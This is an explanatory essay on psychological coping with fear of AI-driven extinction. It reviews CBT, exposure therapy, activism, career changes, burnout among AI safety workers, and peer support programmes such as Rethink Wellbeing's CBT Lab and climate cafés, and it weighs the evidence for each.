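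Studies support the link between mood and forecasts. In 1983 Johnson and Tversky found that people who had just read a sad newspaper-style story about a death gave higher estimates of how often people die from other causes, including ones unrelated to the story. In 2006 Strunk and colleagues asked people to predict events in their own lives and then checked what happened. People with more symptoms of depression were more likely to have been too pessimistic.

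These studies give people a reason not to revise their P(doom) on a terrible night. They don't show that a depressed person's estimate is wrong, because a cheerful person's may be too low. Someone could write down their P(doom) on several ordinary mornings and several bad evenings without looking at the earlier figures. If the estimate goes from 10% to 40% and back within a week, and nothing has happened in AI, most of the movement comes from mood, which is a reason to hold off decisions about money or children until the number settles.

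### Testing a catastrophic prediction

In CBT, a therapist treats a frightening thought as a prediction and helps the client find out whether it comes true. A woman who has made a mistake at work might say she is 80% sure that her manager will sack her by Friday. On Friday she checks whether it happened. After a few weeks of such predictions, she has a record of how often her fears come true.

LaFreniere and Newman (2020) studied this method in 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent, excessive worry. Participants recorded their worries for ten days and followed the outcomes for a month. About 91% of their predictions did not come true, and people with more false predictions tended to improve more.

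Nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in this way. If everyone is still alive in 2030, that is consistent with either a 5% or a 50% risk of extinction by 2100. A therapist treating a fear of flying can point to crash statistics that hardly anyone disputes, but one treating a fear of AI would have to take a side among experts who disagree, probably without training in the subject.

In about a week, a client can test some of the beliefs that go along with her fear. She may believe that if she stops following forecasts for a week, she will miss something she needed to act on, or that her sister will laugh if she brings up the subject.

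People can also check the shorter-term forecasts behind their P(doom). In August 2023, a commenter told bethhw that many people online had thought in December 2022 that the world might be nearly apocalyptic by August, and it wasn't. But checking can also raise an estimate. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave only a 30% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Klainerman recounts. Anyone who was calm because they thought such feats were decades away should have become more worried, though the result is little evidence about whether people can control such systems.

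### When uncertainty is the hardest part

Some people find not knowing harder than expecting the worst. Psychologists call this intolerance of uncertainty, a tendency to find uncertain situations unbearable even when a bad outcome is unlikely. Someone with a strong tendency of this kind may be no calmer with a 2% estimate of doom than with a 20% one, because they still don't know what will happen.

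Ruby describes a related temptation to raise one's P(doom) until it feels certain. People who are certain of doom know where they stand, and bad news hurts less when they have no hope to lose. In 2016, de Berker and colleagues found something similar on a much smaller scale. They had 45 volunteers guess whether a snake was hiding under a rock on a screen, and gave them a painful electric shock whenever there was one. People were most stressed when the chance of a shock was about 50%, and less stressed when they knew a shock was coming. Ruby tries to keep the uncertainty in mind, although this feels harder than concluding that everyone will die.

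Therapists can treat this difficulty without discussing whether AI is dangerous. In a 2022 trial, Dugas and colleagues had adults with generalised anxiety disorder test their beliefs about uncertainty, for example by leaving a small decision unplanned and seeing how it went. The participants who did this improved much more than people on a waiting list. Someone distressed by AI might begin by booking a restaurant without reading the reviews, and work up to hearing a new P(doom) estimate without looking for a second opinion.

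People who can't stop checking can try exposure and response prevention (ERP), as Ruby recommends. A client and her therapist list her triggers, such as a podcast clip or a colleague's remark, and the rituals that follow, such as looking up what three optimists think, asking a chatbot, or asking her husband whether they'll be all right. They rank the triggers by how much fear each one causes. She starts with an easier one, such as the clip, and does none of the rituals after listening to it. She might write down, "AI may kill us and it may not, and I won't find out tonight." The fear often fades if she waits, but even if it doesn't, she learns that she can get through the evening without an answer.

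Her husband needs to know the plan, because his reassurance is one of the rituals. He can tell her he sees that she's frightened and offer to go for a walk with her, but he shouldn't give her a number.

Exposure and response prevention (ERP) has good evidence for OCD. In a 2005 trial by Foa and colleagues, 62% of the people who started it responded, compared with 8% of those who took a placebo. ERP also suits fears that nobody can disprove, since many people with OCD fear things that might happen years later, such as an illness from something they touched. Repeated checking may add to their doubt. In a 2003 study by van den Hout and Kindt, people who repeatedly checked a virtual gas stove came to trust their memory of it less, although their memory was no less accurate.

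Those patients had OCD, though, and many people who look up forecasts don't. People with OCD also often recognise that what they fear is unlikely, while someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% may still believe that estimate after careful thought. For that person, ERP can aim to reduce the checking without trying to change the belief. It shouldn't stop them from reading about AI when they have a reason to, such as a vote or a decision about work.

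### Lowering an estimate without misleading anyone

Someone who helps a frightened person lower their P(doom) may be misleading them. When Boaz Barak told young people in *You will be OK* that they would be OK, readers replied that nobody could honestly promise this, and he added a note about the title. One reader then agreed that people most likely will be OK, but thought the less likely outcomes still deserved serious attention. A therapist who talks a client down from 30% to 1% to help the client sleep is taking a position on AI that she probably can't defend, and the client may stop trusting her after the next alarming resignation. ClimateCope, a treatment for climate distress, avoids this problem by not disputing the threat.

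But overestimating the risk is also a mistake and can do harm. The reader who nearly changed careers because of MacAskill's 20% would have done so for a number MacAskill later gave up. People may also drop out of courses or decide against children they wanted. If someone discovers that they mistook a forecast of financial losses for one of extinction, their new estimate is more accurate, and they needn't distrust it just because it is a relief.

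A therapist can help a client check their reasoning without suggesting a figure. If a client puts the chance of doom at 60%, the therapist might ask where the number came from, what event and date it refers to, and what evidence would raise or lower it. One client may realise that it came from a single podcast and settle on "somewhere between 2% and 20%". Another may answer every question well and stay at 60%, and the therapist can then turn to how the client is sleeping and what they want to do with the next few years.

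## Activism and career change as ways of coping

Activists often tell frightened newcomers that action is the antidote to anxiety. A longtime volunteer with PauseAI, a movement that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, says this to every new recruit. If this is true, problem-focused coping such as joining a campaign may both improve humanity's chances and help the person sleep better. But it can also do only one of these, since people can be exhausted by a campaign that succeeds or feel happier working on one that is hopeless.

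Action might relieve dread by giving people a sense of control, because after months of reading forecasts they are doing something that could change them. Campaigners also meet people who don't find their fear strange. Action can give meaning to a year that would otherwise feel like waiting, and it leaves less time for looking up other people's P(doom) estimates.

These explanations lead to different advice. If activism helps mainly by providing company, joining a choir might help as much as joining a campaign, and writing to a minister on one's own would help very little. If it helps mainly by giving people a sense of control, the relief should fade once they decide that their campaign isn't working. If it helps only by occupying their time, carpentry would work just as well, and perhaps better, since people who campaign about AI have to keep reading about it.

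### From a breakdown to a local group

The PauseAI volunteer became increasingly anxious about extinction over about a year from March 2023. During that time they donated to organisations working on AI risk, helped with projects to bring people into the field, and volunteered online, but they knew they were holding back. One evening they broke down sobbing in the shower, convinced that the world was going to end and that they weren't doing enough to stop it.

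One volunteer decided to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they hated the idea, and set up a PauseAI group in Phoenix, Arizona, on their own. They started with flyers because handing someone a piece of paper seemed hard to get wrong, even for a person with social anxiety. They expected mockery, but almost everyone was nice and they had fun. The group now holds regular events. A state legislator drafted an AI transparency bill after one meeting with the volunteer.

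The volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, and describes the campaigning as playing to outs, meaning acting on whatever chance of success remains. They describe their current state as "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't", but the anxiety is about giving presentations and talking to people, not about the end of the world.

This is encouraging, but a year of donating and online volunteering hadn't calmed them. Several things changed after the breakdown. They met people face to face, saw results that few new campaigners can expect, and did what they call a lot of processing. Handing out flyers also tested their prediction that strangers would humiliate them, a test a CBT therapist might have suggested. That explains why they became less afraid of strangers, but it doesn't explain why their fear of extinction also eased.

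Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where people from different companies worked through the same hazards. Nobody intended the meetings as emotional support, but they kept this person from feeling alone with a difficult problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose essays Scammell and DivineMango include in their list, is drawn to the difficulty of the problem. He compares it to a rickety ladder leading into a dark tunnel, and part of him badly wants to climb down.

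Another person found that trying to help with AI safety made them sadder than working on animal welfare or poverty had. They lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based, and thought that people who did would find few others nearby who understood. They advised others to call their members of Congress every month or two, delete Twitter and otherwise not think about AI much. They also remembered enjoying a game of soccer in a park with people from the field.

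### Activism and depression among students

Most research on whether activism helps activists is about climate change. For *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues surveyed 284 students at American universities in late 2020. They asked how often worry about the climate disturbed the students' sleep or concentration, and measured symptoms of depression and general anxiety. They also asked how often the students had joined protests, organised petitions or done similar things before the pandemic.

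Students who were more anxious about climate change tended to be more depressed, but this link was weaker among activists. Among students who did little activism, each extra point on a five-point scale of climate anxiety was associated with 3.3 more points on a 24-point depression scale. Among those who did a lot, the increase was 0.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size. Recycling and saving energy did not weaken the link.

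The finding is fragile. The researchers ran eight tests of this kind, and only one gave a positive result, with a p-value of 0.037. If action made no difference, eight independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about a quarter of the time, though these tests overlapped and so weren't independent. The effect accounted for 1.3% of the variation in depression, and activism didn't weaken the link between climate anxiety and general anxiety. Activists had more climate anxiety than other students and were about as depressed.

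Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2022) that activists may benefit from having like-minded people to talk through their feelings with. That is plausible, but the study did not measure how much company participants had.

### Why a correlation can't show that action calms people

If activists are less depressed than other worried people, activism may have lifted their mood, or depression may have kept others from taking part. In Yale Daily News' *Yale researchers find collective activism can be a buffer for ecoanxiety*, Laelia Benoit, another of the researchers, described students who felt paralysed and did nothing, or only recycled. One of the most distressed students in the survey wanted to join a climate group but found it very hard to meet people during the pandemic. Friends, money and free time could also explain the pattern, because they make it easier to campaign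 and to stay cheerful.

A correlation can also hide a benefit. People who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't, even though painkillers work. Similarly, activists could be more anxious than other people because anxious people become activists, even if campaigning calms them.

*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026), a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 34,206 participants, found an average correlation of 0.24 between environmental anxiety and behaviour that helps the environment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.36 for public action such as activism and 0.22 for private behaviour such as saving energy. Results varied so much that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61, so in some settings anxious people may do less than others.

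The meta-analysis examined whether anxious people take action, not whether taking action makes them less anxious. Of its 60 results, 53 came from one-time surveys. Still, committed activists are not unusually calm, which suggests that activism doesn't reliably get rid of anxiety.

Some studies link activism to poorer mental health. In Canada, *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge* found that individual action was associated with less psychological distress and collective action with more, as an earlier study had found after severe bushfires. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* found that the more committed activists worried more and had poorer mental health, although they felt more able to make a difference.

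### Following activists for a year

In *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026) questioned 241 people in the UK, aged 16 to 35, and again after six months and a year. At the start, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were neither.

After six months, the activists and volunteers had better wellbeing than people in the comparison group who had started at the same level. They also felt more hopeful about the climate and more connected to others, and had fewer symptoms of general anxiety and depression. But distress about climate change had increased among the activists, though not among those who only volunteered on local environmental projects.

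By the end of the year, the activists and volunteers were less upset by climate change than people who had started at the same level, and it interfered less with their daily lives. Their wellbeing was still better, but the gap had shrunk from 5.6 points to 2.2 on a seven-question scale. The groups no longer clearly differed in general anxiety and depression.

The study also tested two of the possible explanations. Feeling more connected to other people accounted for about 13% of the improvement in wellbeing. But people whose sense of connection or hope had grown tended to be more distressed about the climate later. Feeling connected to others may therefore make activists happier without making the threat less frightening. In a discussion group, one activist said that knowing others were there brought "a lot of hope and calm", while another wrote in a journal that they felt they weren't doing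 enough.

The participants were already active when the study began, so it can't show what happens to people who have just joined. They had also chosen their own groups, and only 127 of the 241 completed the last survey. The six-month survey took place during a very hot summer when some British activists faced long prison sentences, which may explain part of the rise in distress. New campaigners therefore won't necessarily feel worse for six months and then better.

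### A course that got people to act

Lenhard, Fernández de la Cruz and colleagues (2026) report a fairer test in *‘Sustainable Choices’*, a randomised trial that compared their five-week online course for Swedish adults with a waiting list. Participants thought about their values, learned which habits produce the most emissions and set themselves goals. Later modules covered talking to others about the climate, advocacy and making a long-term plan.

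The trial enrolled 694 people. According to the results paper, also titled *‘Sustainable Choices’*, the course increased climate-friendly behaviour (effect size d = 0.34) and participants' sense of meaning and purpose (d = 0.23). Participants changed what they ate and bought and became more engaged with the issue, but did not change how they travelled. Wellbeing, worry about the climate and low mood did not change significantly.

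The course got people to act and made life feel more meaningful, but it didn't noticeably reduce their worry. The gain in meaning may have come from thinking about values rather than from eating less meat. The trial also had limited ability to detect relief. Participants had to be interested in sustainable living but not distressed, so many may have had little worry to begin with, and the researchers measured worry with only two questions. Most of the behaviour was private, and public action such as a weekly protest might have a different effect.

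*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a shorter experiment in which a positive, action-oriented video also did not reduce teenagers' climate anxiety, though watching a video is not the same as acting. People can also feel better without doing more, since ClimateCope lowered distress without changing participants' climate action.

### Strain among people who do this for a living

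Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. If working on a threat relieved the fear of it, people who do so full-time should be fairly relaxed. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez in July 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on high-impact careers. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

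Respondents picked the psychological challenges they faced from a list, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%). Only 22% picked fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder, but 52% said the challenges harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

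The survey didn't show how these people felt before they took up the work, it combined AI with other causes, and people under strain may have been more willing to answer. It is therefore weak evidence that the work harms people, but it does show that many remain anxious while doing it.

Rodriguez recalled feeling a high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had learned something important and could help. Therapists told her this reaction is common and that people often then enter a constant low-level state of emergency and compulsively check the news. One respondent described swinging between frantic work and deep burnout. Another wrote that because the need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

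A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought these problems might have little to do with extinction, because young academics report similar ones. In a survey by the journal *Nature*, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. In a meta-analysis, 24% of PhD students had significant symptoms of depression, while 29% of Greenberg's respondents reported hopelessness or depression. The reader suspected that people in AI safety prefer to believe they suffer because their work matters so much, since that explanation is more flattering.

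Someone else replied that academia is notorious for bad pay and insecure jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar figures might mean that the subject itself is a strain. The first reader answered that many AI safety jobs are insecure too. The surveys used different questions and sampled different people, so they can't settle the argument. The cause matters because a researcher worn out by short contracts needs a longer contract more than they need to talk about mortality.

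### Treating AI as an emergency

Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, accepts that AI may kill everyone but argues that most people should not put off sleep, friends and hobbies because of it. Her argument depends on how long the emergency will last and how well people know what to do about it.

People can get more done for a while by skipping sleep, running up debts or calling in favours, but this leaves them with fewer resources later. It can make sense when a deadline is five hours away, but over a year a person who sleeps normally will probably achieve more. Salamon would not be surprised if the most dangerous period came within a couple of years, or after more than thirty.

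Even a short deadline justifies exhaustion only if the extra work is likely to help. A woman who will lose her home unless she pays the mortgage knows exactly what she needs, so a few months of overtime in a mind-numbing job may be worth it. Nobody has equally clear instructions for making AI safe. Salamon therefore thinks good health, wide knowledge and close friendships are more likely to help than extra hours spent on a plan that may be wrong. She puts more weight on this point than on the timescale, so her argument still applies to people who expect disaster within five years. Hubinger's remark in 2026 that Anthropic had no plan yet suggests that there are still no clear instructions.

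She is glad when people push their limits on something that excites them, and allows that a few people with unusually good plans may be right to make sacrifices. She also thinks that fear of AI can act as a wake-up call, prompting someone to make friends now or try research that might fail. To distinguish these responses from burning out, she looks at whether the person is becoming more capable. Exercising and taking an interest in new things suggest that they are, while living on stimulants in a filthy flat with no time to read a textbook suggests that they aren't.

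One commenter thought that people burn out mainly because of bad working conditions, such as heavy expectations with little power or support, or because a community they were counting on never appeared. If so, telling them to pace themselves puts too little responsibility on their employers. Someone replied that some people use the emergency as an excuse not to fix those conditions.

Salamon's example of wasted effort is a person who exhausts themselves in a random machine-learning internship because AI risk seems to demand it. *You're not burning out because you're tired* describes pressures that keep people in such positions, including the ideal of heroic responsibility and managers who make leaving feel like a betrayal by calling people crucial to the mission.

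### Rejection, short contracts and lost hobbies

People who change careers to work on AI safety often find few permanent jobs. One forum reader cited an estimate of about 1,100 full-time workers at AI safety organisations in 2025. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many last only a few months, after which fellows have to apply for something else.

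Even the fellowships are hard to get. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants in 2024 and more recently between 4% and 7%. Someone who applies to ten programmes, with an independent 5% chance at each, has about a 40% chance of getting into at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because different programmes will often reject an applicant for the same weakness.

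People who get into an AI safety fellowship may still not find a steady job. MATS followed up with 18 people five months after they finished an extended fellowship. Six were doing independent research and three were unemployed. About 80% of MATS alumni have stayed in AI safety, but one forum reader suspected that many move from one temporary job to another.

Rejection is especially painful for someone who turned to AI safety work to relieve their dread. An accountant turned down by an AI safety programme may conclude that they can't help prevent the end of the world, not just that they have missed out on a job. But places are limited, so a rejection doesn't show that the applicant can't help. They may still be able to campaign, donate or do useful work in another field.

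Some people enter the AI safety field and then leave it. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a resident on a summer programme who was already well connected and fairly sure they would make a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly and returned to a more conventional path. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout. They already struggled to separate work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area people talked about AI safety at lunch, at home and at parties.

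People who change careers can't always go back. One effective altruist gave up working with children for a career they hoped would do more good. They were unproductive and unhappy for years, but stayed because many people around them were suffering and still working. When they tried to return to their old career, they could no longer do it as well, and the family support they had counted on had fallen through.

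People may also give up interests unrelated to AI. Salamon heard from many people who had lost the ability to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests after joining effective altruism or AI safety. Scammell and DivineMango's list includes an essay by Tsvi, who often sees people stop playing with ideas for fun to do something more relevant to alignment. Tsvi thinks this destroys a bright part of them. Giving up other interests also removes a source of relief, because someone whose job, friends and hobbies all concern AI can't get away from the subject after a bad week at work.

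### Joining a weekly group

Suppose a librarian who worries about AI joins a group that meets weekly to write to politicians and plan a stall at the local market. She risks little, because she keeps her job and her other friends and can leave whenever she likes. Based on the climate studies, she has reason to hope for company and a sense of purpose, but less reason to expect her fear to go away. She may even feel worse at first, because she will hear more about AI.

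Whether an activist group helps someone distressed by AI risk depends largely on what the group does. If its members spend the evening planning a campaign stall and then go to the pub, a distressed member gets a task she can finish and people to talk to. If they mostly exchange alarming news and estimates of doom, she may go home and read about AI risk until two in the morning. She could ask the group to limit the news to ten minutes, or find another group.

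After two or three months, she can look at how she is sleeping, whether she still sees other friends, and how she feels when she misses a meeting. If missing one makes her panic, she may be using the group for reassurance, as she might use a news feed. If she enjoys the meetings but is as frightened as ever, the group is still worthwhile, but she may want other help with the fear.

### Resigning in a panic

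Suppose an accountant with two children reads Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic one night, hardly sleeps, and resigns the next morning to retrain as an alignment researcher. He will probably feel better within hours, because resigning feels like proof that he takes the danger seriously and he no longer has to wonder what to do. Similarly, one reader of Salamon's essay admitted to being drawn to emergencies because every move in them is forced and there are no awkward choices to weigh.

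Someone who quits a job to work on AI risk may find that the relief fades before their savings run out. They have lost their salary, their colleagues and a reason to get up, all of which help people cope with fear, and they now have to compete for fellowships. If they are desperate enough to take any job in AI, they may also increase the risk. Zvi Mowshowitz warns that people who go into AI to help usually end up working mainly on making it more capable.

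By Salamon's reasoning, he should ask what resigning now would achieve that resigning in three months wouldn't. Usually the answer is nothing. He could use those months to take an evening course, talk to people who do the work, apply for a few positions and find out whether a campaign group needs an accountant. If he still wants to change careers after sleeping properly for several weeks, he can do so with savings and perhaps a job offer.

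A quick resignation isn't always a mistake. Someone with a job offer, a year's savings and a job they have disliked for years may need little further reason to leave. The accountant had none of these, but he may still be able to undo his decision by calling his manager on Thursday. The PauseAI volunteer, who firmly believes in action, tells people in an acute crisis to put getting well first, because others will carry on the work while they recover.

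## Peer support groups and community mental-health resources

Companionship was one of the clearer benefits in the studies of climate activists, and people can look for it without joining a campaign. Peer support is organised help among people with the same problem, with or without a trained facilitator. A woman might tell a peer group that she cried in the supermarket after reading about a new AI model. The other members have also been distressed about AI, and she may later listen to one of them in turn.

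Therapists are trained to treat mental illness, answer to a professional body in most countries, and don't bring their own fears about AI into the session. Coaches help clients with goals such as managing time or choosing between jobs, and usually anyone can become one. People on a discussion forum may be kind and well informed, but nobody has agreed to look after anyone else. When bethhw asked the Effective Altruism Forum for help, she got thoughtful replies, but no one had arranged to check on her a week later.

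Campaign groups also provide company, but their purpose is to change policy. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* is sympathetic about stress and hopelessness, and responds by inviting readers to write letters, protest and join. It treats denial and compartmentalising mainly as obstacles to action. For people unmoved by the risk of extinction, it suggests making the subject personal by pointing out that everyone they care about will die. That may be good advice for campaigners, but people already losing sleep over their children don't need this reminder.

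### What is still running in late 2026

The best-known directory is the list of resources that Scammell and DivineMango published in April 2022 and revised a year later. Besides essays on coping, it covers practices such as meditation and lists eight therapists and twelve coaches with their prices. The essays are as useful as ever, but the details on prices and availability are more than three years old, and at least two of the people listed were fully booked or on leave when the revision came out. One reader wanted the list arranged by problem, so that someone could look up what they were feeling and find two relevant posts. A frightened newcomer now has to read through dozens of summaries, including some with calls to take on more responsibility.

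The list also mentions coaching through AI Safety Support, an organisation that gave career advice to people who wanted to enter the field. A health coach, Shay Gestal, offered weekly sessions to people interested in AI safety work. The sessions were once free but cost $125 by April 2023. A second coach would join and offer free sessions only if funding came through. The offer may have ended since then, so it is worth checking before relying on it.

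The EA Mental Health Navigator began in October 2019, when a volunteer started meeting people from the effective altruism community, asking about their needs, location and insurance, and looking for care that suited them. This grew into an advisory service, which closed permanently in early 2024. According to Mental Health Navigator (2025), most of its volunteers had moved on to new jobs, and the charity couldn't afford the £400 to £500 it cost to recruit and train each replacement.

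The navigator split into two websites in 2025. One, now called MentNav, lists free and cheap mental-health resources for anyone. The other keeps the name EA Mental Health Navigator and has tables of therapists and coaches for effective altruists, which Julia Wise manages. The charity has no plans to revive the advisory service, partly because chatbots have become good at finding this kind of information. It concedes that people may miss having someone sympathetic to talk to.

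That loss may matter more than it sounds, because a directory is hardest to use for people who are too low to email strangers. In *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a forum post from August 2026, the writer had looked for a therapist and hadn't found the existing lists very helpful. A coach replied that the navigator listed 80 providers and that there was plenty of capacity. Yet the coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from effective altruists outside conferences in almost five years, and had taken on fewer than half of them.

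At least two small groups have dealt directly with feelings about AI. Undenial Club is a monthly discussion for people who expect AI to cut their lives short, and its organiser started it specifically to work on denial. Someone trained in peer support led an online meeting with almost the same description on PauseAI's chat server. The AI Feelings Circle is a free, hour-long online meeting every second Saturday. Three to nine people attend, each gets two timed turns to speak without interruption, and anyone can simply listen. The host, an AI researcher who also leads groups on emotions, runs it in their spare time. Neither group gives the date of its latest meeting, and groups that depend on one volunteer often lapse, so readers may want to contact the organiser first.

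A search for "AI support group" may also turn up support for a different problem. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) is about people who became unhealthily attached to a chatbot or lost touch with reality while using one. They could probably offer someone who fears extinction sympathy, but little shared experience. General anxiety groups are easier to find. ADAA, an American anxiety and depression charity, runs four free online communities, the largest with over 100,000 members. Many members will know what it is like to lose sleep to anxiety, though few are likely to have thought much about AI alignment.

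### Inside a guided peer group

Rethink Wellbeing, a Dutch non-profit founded in 2023, runs the most developed programme, the CBT Lab. It serves people committed to doing a lot of good, most of them from effective altruism. The programme covers perfectionism, procrastination, low mood and anxiety, and the organisation also mentions existential dread. The organisation's operations lead wrote in August 2026 that people in AI safety would be among the highest priorities for the next intake, planned for November. Applications for that intake closed on 5 October.

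Rethink Wellbeing (2026) describes groups of four to six people who meet online for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks, then again in week 12. A volunteer facilitator leads each group. Facilitators aren't therapists, but a clinical psychologist trains and supervises them. Between meetings, participants read a workbook chapter and practise what it teaches, which brings the total time to four or five hours a week. A participant who spends every evening reading AI forecasts might learn to notice what prompts this, try a different response on three evenings, and tell the group how it went.

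The programme is free, thanks to grants, but participants pay a deposit of $200, or under $50 if they live in a poorer country or are short of money. They get it back if they attend eight of the nine sessions and fill in the surveys. The deposit gives people a reason to attend when they don't feel like it, though it might also push them to attend when they need to rest.

### What happened to the participants

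Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, followed 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. Depression fell in all three years. On a questionnaire that runs from 0 to 24, where 5 to 9 counts as mild, the averages changed like this between the start and week 12:

| Year | Depression at the start | Depression at week 12 | Fall in anxiety (scale of 0 to 21) | Sessions attended |
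|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 1.8 | 83% |
| 2024 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 81% |
| 2025 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 90% |

Anxiety fell by a statistically significant amount only in 2025. When the researchers combined several scales, symptom burden fell by about half a standard deviation each year, and positive mental health rose by slightly more.

There was no control group, so although those numbers look like the effect sizes from therapy trials, they show only how much the same people changed over twelve weeks. That change includes any recovery that would have happened anyway, which could be substantial. Whiteford and colleagues estimated in 2013 that 23% of people with untreated major depression recover within three months.

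Results can also look better than they are when they leave out people who dropped out. In 2023 only 3 of 42 participants dropped out. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) reports that 59 people started the standard programme that year, 8 dropped out and 3 skipped the week-12 survey, leaving 48 in its analysis. Suppose those 48 improved by an average of 2.6 points on the depression scale and the other 11 didn't improve at all. The average for everyone who started would then be 2.1. That is still an improvement, but some of the people who left may have got worse.

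Rethink Wellbeing (2023) announced a randomised trial for the following year, but the study it registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let participants choose among several versions of the programme, which made it a weaker test. Kuhlmeier and colleagues compared three of these versions: the standard groups (57 people), a version with less guidance (43), and groups that taught Internal Family Systems, a therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts (37). They found no reliable difference in outcomes, but with groups this small, they could easily have missed a moderate one. People in the version with less guidance attended only 51% of their sessions, which suggests that regular meetings with the same few people help keep participants involved.

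Rethink Wellbeing largely evaluated its own programme, though it had a university partner in Karlsruhe. At least four of the paper's seven authors have worked or volunteered at the organisation, including Inga Grossmann, who managed it and its research, and Akin, its programme manager. The paper states openly that the study had no control group. The organisation's advertisement for the programme does too, but also calls the study a "controlled clinical trial".

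Its claims about productivity need more careful reading. The 2024 report credits participants with eight extra working hours a week, but only 2.7 of those were additional hours worked. The rest comes from participants' own estimate that they had become about 19% more productive. One reader of the 2023 announcement worried that participants would feel they had to show a gain, even though pressure to be productive had made many of them unwell. The programme manager at the time replied that productivity attracts people, and that the sessions address the belief that one has to be productive to be worth anything.

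None of the scales includes questions about AI. They cover things such as depression, anxiety, loneliness and self-esteem, and someone could improve on all of them while still expecting to die in ten years. Rethink Wellbeing's *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week* (2026) quotes two participants with links to AI safety, who praise the programme for helping with motivation and a frightening career decision. That may be exactly the right help for a burned-out alignment researcher, but a retired nurse who is terrified of AI might not be eligible for the programme.

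### Climate cafés and the ten steps

People worried about the climate have had support groups for longer. Jess Pepper started the first climate café in a Scottish village in 2015, as a place to talk about the climate over tea and cake and perhaps plan something together. The Climate Psychology Alliance, a British network of therapists and researchers, later developed a version focused on listening, which borrowed from death cafés, where strangers meet to talk about dying. The Alliance's climate cafés have no speaker, and facilitators steer people away from solutions and back to how they feel. Participants often begin by choosing a natural object, such as a shell or a leaf, and saying what it brings to mind.

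The Good Grief Network, which LaUra Schmidt and Aimee Lewis Reau founded in the United States in 2016, is more structured. Its groups work through ten steps, one per meeting, in a format adapted from twelve-step programmes for addiction. Members start by accepting the severity of the predicament and learning to live with uncertainty. They then face their own mortality, practise gratitude and rest. In the eighth step they grieve the harm they have caused, and in the tenth they put their energy back into meaningful efforts.

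Someone could adapt either format for AI, but the ten steps would need more changes. Scientists overwhelmingly agree that people are heating the planet, but AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of extinction. A group whose first step is accepting the danger would be asking members to settle an open question. The eighth step is based on the idea that everyone shares some of the blame. That might suit an engineer who helped train large models, but most people who fear AI had no part in building it.

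Nobody appears to have tested either format in a randomised trial. Research on climate cafés has relied mostly on interviews with people who attended or ran them. They often describe relief at being heard, but people who disliked their first café are unlikely to be interviewed. Baudon and Jachens (2021) reviewed 34 publications on treating eco-anxiety. Many recommended joining a group, but few included tests of their advice. Bhupati, Alexander and colleagues (2026) undertook a systematic review, *Nature-Based and Community-Level Responses to Climate Distress in Young People*, because the response to young people's climate distress had focused on formal psychological help for individuals.

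### Being believed

In Greenberg's survey of people working on existential risk and similar causes, 32% reported loneliness or isolation. Even people with plenty of friends can be alone with this fear. *Knowing too much alone* suggests that people in AI safety and governance may know very few listeners who can sit with their distress without dismissing it, such as by saying that people have always predicted the end of the world, or catastrophising in return, such as by asking how long they have left. The writer admits that the argument relies on analogy with other groups, but many people would recognise both reactions.

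Responding to someone's distress with validation can have measurable effects, at least for an hour. In a 2011 experiment by Shenk and Fruzzetti, students did stressful mental arithmetic and told an experimenter how they felt. They became more upset and their hearts beat faster when the experimenter dismissed their feelings than when the experimenter said the feelings made sense. A support group can acknowledge that a member is terrified of AI without endorsing his estimate that a catastrophe is 90% likely.

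Trials of peer support for other problems are fairly encouraging. In 2011 Pfeiffer and colleagues pooled seven randomised trials of peer support for depression, with 869 participants, and found that it reduced symptoms by 0.59 standard deviations more than usual care did. In seven smaller trials it did about as well as group CBT. The results of a 2021 review by Lyons and colleagues were less encouraging. Group peer support for people with mental health conditions had a small benefit for personal recovery, meaning a sense of living well with the condition, but no clear effect on symptoms. Thompson and colleagues saw a similar pattern among climate activists, whose sense of connection was associated with better wellbeing but didn't make the threat less upsetting.

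### Rehearsing the fear together

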